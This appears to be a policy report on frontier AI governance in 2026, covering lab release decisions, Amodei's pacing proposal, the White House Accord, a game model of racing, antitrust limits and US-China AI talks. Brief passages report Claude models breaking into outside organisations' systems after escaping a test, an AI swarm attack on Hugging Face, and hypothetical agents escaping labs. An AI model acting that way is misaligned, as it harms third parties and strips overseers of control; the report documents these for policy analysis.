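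*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that paying users and developers got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day it launched. Google, by contrast, opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users on 28 October. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index at the time.

| Model | Ordinary customers | Approved users |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Fable, with strong cyber and biology safeguards | Mythos, by application |
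| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Days after the first users, with defensive cyber tasks only | First access, with more cyber functions promised |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Paying users, from the first day | Not a condition of access for paying users |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | No access at launch | Selected users only |

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell most of a model's abilities while limiting its hacking skills. This would make sense for a lab worried mainly about cyberattacks, and it costs little revenue because most customers do not need to write attacks. Google's approach gave up more sales, at least at first. It would make sense for a lab worried about a model's risks, or for one that lacked the chips to serve everybody.

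There is independent evidence of the danger OpenAI cited. AISI tested both Astra models with their safeguards off and no defenders at work. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and concludes that this supports OpenAI's Critical rating.

### Why Chinese labs publish their weights

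Many Chinese labs still release the weights of their best models for free. They do so partly to gain wide adoption, and perhaps also because they are short of chips, as Moonshot was in July. Open weights also help them reach foreign customers who would not send confidential data to a Chinese company but can run the model on their own machines.

Prestige is another reason to release models. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that publishing earns respect and helps to attract talent. A company gives up little by sharing a model if it expects any lead to be brief, and even less if it is behind its competitors.

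The Chinese government checks AI services before they reach the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion. The measures require output to reflect "core socialist values", but they set no limit on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They also do not cover models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a lab could use a dangerous model internally without breaking them.

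Some Chinese developers have begun to withhold model weights. Alibaba, which has published the weights of many models, launched its flagship Qwen3-Max in September 2025 without publishing its weights. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing its weights. In both cases customers could use the model immediately, so the developer was protecting its income rather than limiting a dangerous capability.

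The clearest contrast with Anthropic is Z.ai, which published the weights of GLM-5.3 despite the model's skill at cyberattacks. Z.ai may have judged the danger differently. It may also have thought that withholding the model would achieve little once American labs were selling comparable models, even though those had safeguards.

### Motives and missing comparisons

Most of the evidence about why labs withhold or release models comes from the labs themselves, which have a strong incentive to call a decision cautious when it also saves computing power or attracts publicity. Outside tests such as AISI's can confirm that a capability is dangerous, but not that the danger was the reason for a lab's decision.

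Isolating the effect of a rival is even harder. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April and sold Fable to the public nine weeks later, around the time OpenAI was showing GPT-5.6 to officials. Fear of being overtaken might have hurried the release, but Anthropic had also spent those weeks building the safeguards it had said it would need. Nobody can observe how long Anthropic would have waited without competition from OpenAI, or whether OpenAI would have delayed Astra for longer without competition from Anthropic.

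Trump's decision in May is a rare case in which the person responsible openly gave the race as the reason. But the delay lasted only 12 days, and companies had other objections to the draft. The lead over China may have been Trump's real concern, or just the easiest reason to give in public.

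## Company pledges to slow down together

A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to a competitor within weeks, so offers to slow down usually depend on what other labs do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but by June it was saying, in an essay from its Anthropic Institute, that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that these conditions were demanding. Several well-resourced labs in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

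An earlier appeal, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all labs to pause training for six months but had no such mechanism. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then anyway, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful AI from models that weak.

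### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. He believes this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which makes him fear that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if labs used the time for safety research.

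His plan has three steps. First, every frontier lab would give embedded evaluators ongoing access to its work. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

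Anthropic committed only to the first step, which provides a way to check whether labs are keeping to a limit on the pace of AI development. The labs had not yet agreed on such a limit, and the step does not itself slow development.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, adds Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to those who agreed within hours. But approving of an essay is easy, and the agreement that all their companies signed later that month contained no limit on speed.

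### The White House Accord

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of controls that the companies promised. A company must monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team must check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator must check it again, and an independent committee of the board must receive the reports and see that the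 company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

Under the first layer, companies must also make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Models at several of the companies had already done so. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test.

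Nothing enforces the Accord except the companies' reputations. It contains no penalties, creates no legal duties and names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, and Zuckerberg described the Accord as "a start" in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). The companies disagree about how large the risks are, according to the same report. Leaving out speed may have made it easier for all six to sign.

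### What a calibrated model implies about the Accord

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a game model to the Accord. Three equal labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. The game covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that reaches the end earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. But hurrying leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stood to gain.

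The model's main inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which falls to about 40% if the government caps each company's risk. Gan assumes racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, then sets the strength of competition in the model to produce the 50% figure.

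Each lab weighs the benefit of one more month of delay against the cost. The benefit, V, is the reduction in the total hazard over the takeoff period (for small amounts, a hazard of 0.01 is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe). With N labs, each counts only V/N, because it bears only its share of the danger that its own speed creates. Delay costs the lab r, the monthly discount rate, plus κ(N − 1)π/N for its poorer chance of winning. Here κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. A lab therefore accepts the delay only if

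V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 8.3%. If a common rule slows every lab equally, no lab falls behind the others and the labs together take the whole hazard into account, so the threshold is r, or 0.25%. A month of delay that reduced the hazard by 5% would therefore be well worth it for the three labs together, but no lab would accept it alone.

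| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| All race, but each spends 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |

In this model, the Accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. But if its audits led every lab to raise its safety spending from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, even though the labs would offset some of the added safety by going faster.

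Changing the incentives would do more. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall to 12%. If the labs still competed for it but each took full account of the danger its own research created, the risk would be 33%. The labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings immediately, since none could get ahead. But real labs publish late and selectively, and foreign competitors would read the findings too.

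Gan's conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the assumption that labs choose their own research spending, unrestricted by the Accord. The model leaves out how well audits work and whether a bad report might lead a board to delay an AI model. The assumed 75% chance of catastrophe is also one group's judgement. If the starting risk were 25%, the common rule would lower it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed 50% research share.

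The most effective rule in the table is far stricter than anything Amodei has proposed. It almost stops capability research and lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months. The version that allows at most 12 months of delay is closer to the year or two he hopes for, but it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

A voluntary promise to slow down fails in Gan's model partly because each lab chooses its research share once and keeps it, so no lab can respond if another cheats. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, so they can sustain pacing if they see each other's progress soon enough.

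### What the labs had done by December

Embedded evaluators could provide that information, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both arranged for them. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

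Amodei compares these evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. METR can tell the public that a lab has broken a promise, but it cannot fine the lab.

In November, Amodei outlined a law that would provide some of the missing legal force. Its five principles would require labs to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, admit embedded evaluators, stay below the speed at which AI would build its successors entirely by itself, and pace their progress more generally. The Accord already includes voluntary versions of some of these checks, but it has no equivalent of the last two principles, the two that would slow the labs down. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hoped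 to formalise them over time.

A pledge to slow down requires a way to measure progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit on training compute alone could therefore miss much of the progress it was meant to slow. Limiting measured capabilities would avoid that problem, but the labs would first have to agree on the tests, and existing indexes sometimes put different models ahead.

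No public measurement yet shows a slowdown. In June, Felstead cited METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November. These figures don't prove that the labs ignored their own appeals, since METR had introduced harder tasks and some of the models were probably well into development before September. Nor do new releases, because pacing limits capability gains rather than launches. The clearest known delay is the several weeks OpenAI spent strengthening GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, but that came before Amodei's essay, and OpenAI made the decision alone.

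### The problem of competition law

American labs that agreed to slow down together might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement without considering the justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause looks very much like one.

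The legal risk depends on how the pledge is designed. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then pause work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself, there is little legal risk but also little assurance that the others will pause. A formal agreement gives more assurance but carries the most legal risk. As a middle option, each lab could sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, but one lab's failed test would still restrict another's output. A prosecutor would also use the commitments, notifications and penalties that would make a pause credible as evidence.

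Safety may not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' claim that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. Even the regular meetings promised in the Accord may raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm that Gan cites.

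Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that this uncertainty could deter even joint safety testing. Congress could solve most of the problem by requiring labs to stop at certain capability thresholds, since labs would then be obeying a law rather than conspiring. It could also create a narrow antitrust exemption like the existing one for sharing information about cyberattacks, as an article in Lawfare suggested. But Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's appeal for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

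### Whom a slowdown would protect

Critics suspect that the leading labs want to preserve their lead. Trent writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "functions like a moat". Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it, and that he was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf doubts that any company can be trusted to restrain its own industry. Amodei's essay gives critics some support, because it presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

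Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. He argues that a leading company can do more to raise standards elsewhere, because competitors copy practices that attract staff and customers, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic has sacrificed, but they can look at who would benefit from a particular rule.

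Gan observes that a rule slowing every lab equally keeps the labs in their current order. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, by contrast, the leader waits while its rival catches up. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to an equal limit on everyone's rate of progress than to a limit that affects only the most advanced models. Even an equal limit might be worth having, because Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff and greatly reduces the danger.

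### What China has promised

Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese lab has made a comparable promise to slow down, and no Chinese company signed the Accord. The US government has not pressed for such a promise. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although his summit with Xi Jinping had made some progress, including steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

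Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but American models' measured lead over Chinese models is only a few months. A pact among American labs alone might therefore last only until Chinese models came close enough for a signatory, or the US government, to call it off.

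## What governments have agreed so far

A slowdown that included Chinese labs would probably need an agreement between Washington and Beijing. So far the two governments have agreed to hold talks on AI, set up a channel for reporting incidents, and keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They have not agreed to limit how fast labs develop AI or what they release. Global bodies discuss and study the technology, but none can give orders to a lab.

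### The first talks, in Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes its failure to a mismatch between the delegations. The US sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation moved from AI risks to politics and trade.

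The two sides also wanted different things from the talks. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, while the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies played supporting roles. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks as another way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. Washington wanted a specialised channel on security and AI risk. If that is right, better-qualified delegates would not have been enough, because Chinese engineers would still have been following diplomats' instructions.

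Later that year Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Society describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries before the new round of talks. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its policy depend on the other's. Each already thought it wise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

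The Lima statement is evidence that the United States and China will jointly declare a restraint that each has already chosen for itself. A limit on AI development would be harder to agree on, because a country that kept to it alone could fall behind.

The Geneva channel ended after the American government changed in January 2025, as did the State Department post whose holder had helped lead the talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, favours practical cooperation alongside competition.

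### Three summits in 2026

Official interest revived after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Trump visited Beijing the next month, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping advanced models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of promoting AI development and improving its governance, but did not mention non-state actors.

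Xi made a return visit to Washington on 23–25 September, and each government then published a list of results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
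| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two texts match in substance, and neither commits anyone to more than talking. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The word itself hardly matters, but the difference is a reason to check American accounts of a joint understanding against Chinese ones.

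ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although the two sides also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw these arrangements as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the Lima statement's principle well beyond nuclear weapons.

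Beijing's account is much vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article presents this as Xi's own remark rather than an agreement. It does not mention military AI, the dialogue, or the incident channel, so it does not show whether officials held the November session that both governments had promised.

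Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. A rule about "any military decisions" would cover a drone that picks its own target. Later in the interview he described a narrower rule, that no major military operation should start without human involvement, which might allow such a drone. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons may determine what the United States does in practice, and Trump had ordered an update of it in June, according to Tanner and colleagues. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

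The friendlier tone did not end the dispute over technology. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disagreements that remained. The American rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the leaders met. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

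### How the incident channel might work

If an AI agent escaped from a lab in one country and attacked computers in the other, it could easily look like a deliberate attack by a government, and a prompt warning might prevent retaliation. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that the talks were partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

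The governments have not said publicly what counts as serious. Berkowitz noted this in September, and the threshold was still unclear on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met a threshold based on harm to the other country, but a threshold based on loss of control would have covered it and required Washington to tell Beijing what an unreleased American model could do. Both governments therefore have a reason to prefer a high threshold, even though early warnings would be the most useful.

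Defining an incident is difficult even inside one country. California requires developers to report incidents in four categories of risk. Tanner and colleagues say that California and New York have coordinated on a definition, because different methods could make reports from different places impossible to compare.

It is also unclear who would answer the phone. Bessent's Treasury has taken the lead for the United States, but the people best able to judge whether a model has escaped are at the labs, CAISI and the security agencies. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, might head China's delegation to the talks. An official of that rank could get a decision made quickly but would need specialists to explain a technical warning.

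The governments have also not said what should follow an alert. The recipient might want logs from the affected computers, a promise to shut the model down or permission to question the lab. Without evidence such as logs, the recipient would have to take the sender's word, and a government could use the channel to claim that its deliberate attack was an accident.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such forums last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. However, China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not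 resume until 2024. An AI forum that closed whenever relations worsened would be unavailable when a misunderstanding was most dangerous.

Even if the new channel worked perfectly, it would do little to slow the race, because it would carry news of accidents rather than progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors keep to a slower pace only if each can tell when the other has sped up.

### Should the talks seek limits?

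MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain a technical exchange. Specialists from both governments would meet often and share their methods for testing models before release and for reducing any dangers they found. The first topics would be cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Neither side would give anything up in return for action by the other. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

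They would also exclude the most contentious subjects from the talks, including export controls. The specialists could discuss how to make open-weight models safer, but not press China to stop publishing them. Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry, and the pressure would contradict American policy, which encourages open models at home. The talks would also exclude Chinese access to the best American models. Project Glasswing had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July but included no Chinese institutions, and Amodei had turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access to Mythos.

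Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, wants more ambitious agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's development of AI and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He also favours tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, but would not discuss them in the same talks. Beijing may not find this attractive, since it would be accepting limits while the United States was still trying to extend its lead.

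The industry analyst Paul Triolo proposes something in between, a mechanism for managing crises with agreed red lines. The red lines would cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models and their use by third parties. Most of them concern what people do with AI, not how fast labs improve it. MacCarthy and Schonander think even this is too much to expect from the next phase. They accept that red lines and restrictions on release might come later, after smaller steps have restored some trust.

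What the talks need to achieve depends on which danger they are meant to reduce. China has reason to stop criminals from using a Chinese model against Chinese banks whatever American labs do, so exchanging better tests could be useful without any bargain. Separate action by each country is a less promising way to limit racing, because a country that slowed down would want to know that its rival was slowing too. A technical exchange might eventually make a bargain to slow down possible, for instance by giving both sides the same tests, but it cannot replace one.

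So far the governments have chosen a modest form of cooperation. In his November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for evaluating models before release and for keeping decisions under human control. He proposed no limits on the models themselves. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

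### Safety summits and safety institutes

Wider diplomacy on AI safety began with a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration there recognising that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

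The consensus weakened after that. China signed the final statement of France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined to. India held the next summit in February 2026. The summits have no permanent staff and no power over their participants. Their most lasting product is the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular review of the scientific evidence by an international group of experts.

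The Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, has also moved away from the subject. Its Hiroshima AI Process invites companies to report on how they manage risks. Ministers updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders did not mention it in the texts they adopted a month later.

A group of governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are public bodies that test advanced AI, such as Britain's AISI and the American institute now called CAISI. They share research and try to agree on good testing methods. The network cannot make a lab hand over a model, and China is not a member.

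China's absence matters less for models already on the market. AISI and CAISI were able to test Kimi K3's skill at cyberattacks in July without Beijing's help because Moonshot had made the model available. They have no comparable way to examine a model that a Chinese lab is using only internally. Even if China joined, its government would still have to persuade or compel its labs to cooperate.

### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

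The UN's scientific panel on AI reviews existing research and publishes a report every year. Its members come from all five UN regional groups. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel warned in its first report, in July 2026, that the evidence governments need may become clear only when it is too late to act. It also found that reliable methods of controlling AI agents were lagging behind the agents' abilities. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising the evidence.

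The UN's AI panel is designed differently from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. A full climate assessment takes six or seven years, which would be far too slow for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the AI panel and more influence over its membership, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence and largely prevailed.

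This independence lets the panel work quickly and publish findings that governments dislike. But governments can more easily ignore findings they have not approved. The panel's independence from industry is less certain, because four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies.

Companies, academics and campaigners can take part in the Global Dialogue alongside the UN's member states. It received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first session in July. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity as the top priority, whereas most other groups put safety first. This is an obstacle to creating a UN safety agency, because many of the governments that would have to vote for one are more worried about missing out on AI than about safety.

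The Dialogue cannot make binding rules, and its current mandate allows only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July forum whose participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the US and China first cooperated on specific problems. The participants suggested that one such problem could be how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

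### China's organisation and an American alternative

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Several large emerging economies signed its founding agreement a year later, but few African states and no Western ones did. Beijing says it wants to help other countries build their own AI industries and narrow the "intelligence gap". Some participants in the July forum thought the organisation was mostly for show and had no clear commitments, and that China had done more for poorer countries by giving away models.

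The United States leads a rival grouping, Pax Silica, which it founded in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. It has 24 signatories, and its declaration is not binding. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. Neither grouping was set up to restrain frontier labs, and some countries may join one or the other mainly to get access to technology. Several participants in the forum feared that the two groupings would split the discussion of AI into American and Chinese camps.

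### Why Washington opposes binding rules

Trump objects to international rules mainly because he believes they would slow American companies and cause the country to lose its lead. American officials take a similar position in less prominent settings, such as the Global Dialogue, where a White House adviser emphasised economic growth and the adoption of AI. A treaty that required licences for AI models would also conflict with Trump's June order, which ruled out such licences in the US.

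The administration is willing to impose binding rules on AI. It used export controls to cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's models, and it restricts which chips Chinese companies can buy or rent. But Washington wrote those rules alone and can change them when it likes. A treaty would give other governments some say over American labs, and it might remain in force after it stopped suiting the United States.

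Suspicion of China adds to the resistance. Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "sick conspiracy" intended to help China. According to ChinaTechNews.com, Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" designed to help the United States. Even a sincere offer of restraint is hard to believe when each side suspects that the other's warnings are a trick.

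### What Beijing says it wants

Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He also called for joint efforts to prevent misuse and said AI must stay under human control. A few days later China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

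Some evidence suggests that Beijing means this. In Shenzhen, Xi repeated the point about human control, and China has accepted both the dialogue and the incident channel. Participants in the July forum also saw the main risk categories in international safety reports appearing in Chinese AI law. A government indifferent to these risks would have had less reason to write them into law.

But none of these steps has required China to give up much, and some of them serve its other interests. An appeal to stop guarding against each other is also an argument against American export controls, and leading a new world organisation would bring it prestige. Beijing has not offered to limit its labs, and it did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, despite the model's hacking capabilities. The forum's participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before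 they saw evidence of AGI.

The United States has given up no more than China in these talks, so the same doubts apply to its intentions. Either government could give stronger evidence by using the incident channel to report an embarrassing failure at one of its own labs, or by sending the people who test its models to the dialogue.

No existing arrangement gives anyone the right to inspect an AI lab. That right is central to proposals for a new agency, such as the one Guterres called for in November 2026.

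| Arrangement | Discuss | Assess | Warn | Inspect | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement (US and China) | No | No | No | No | Declares one restraint, without enforcement |
| US-China AI Dialogue | Yes | Planned exchange of testing methods | No | No | No |
| US-China incident channel | No | No | Yes, once it is running | No | No |
| Safety summits | Yes | Through an expert report | In general terms | No | No |
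| Network of safety institutes (without China) | Yes | Members test models that they can get | Through published results | No | No |
| UN scientific panel (40 experts) | No | Yes, from existing research | In its reports | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue (193 states) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (29 signatories) | Yes | No role announced | No role announced | No | No |

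## What the history of the IAEA shows

IAEA inspectors have a legal right to enter nuclear sites in most of the world's countries, but nobody yet has a similar right to enter AI labs. Governments granted the IAEA this right gradually, after failing to agree on a far more ambitious plan. Inspectors have since missed one secret weapons programme and detected another, which nobody stopped. They have also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

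### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, five months after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to create an Atomic Energy Commission. The American proposals began with a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the report concluded that inspection would not be an adequate safeguard if national governments otherwise remained free to exploit atomic energy. It recommended an international authority that would own or run every activity that could produce material for a bomb. Once the authority was working, the United States would stop making nuclear weapons and destroy the ones it had.

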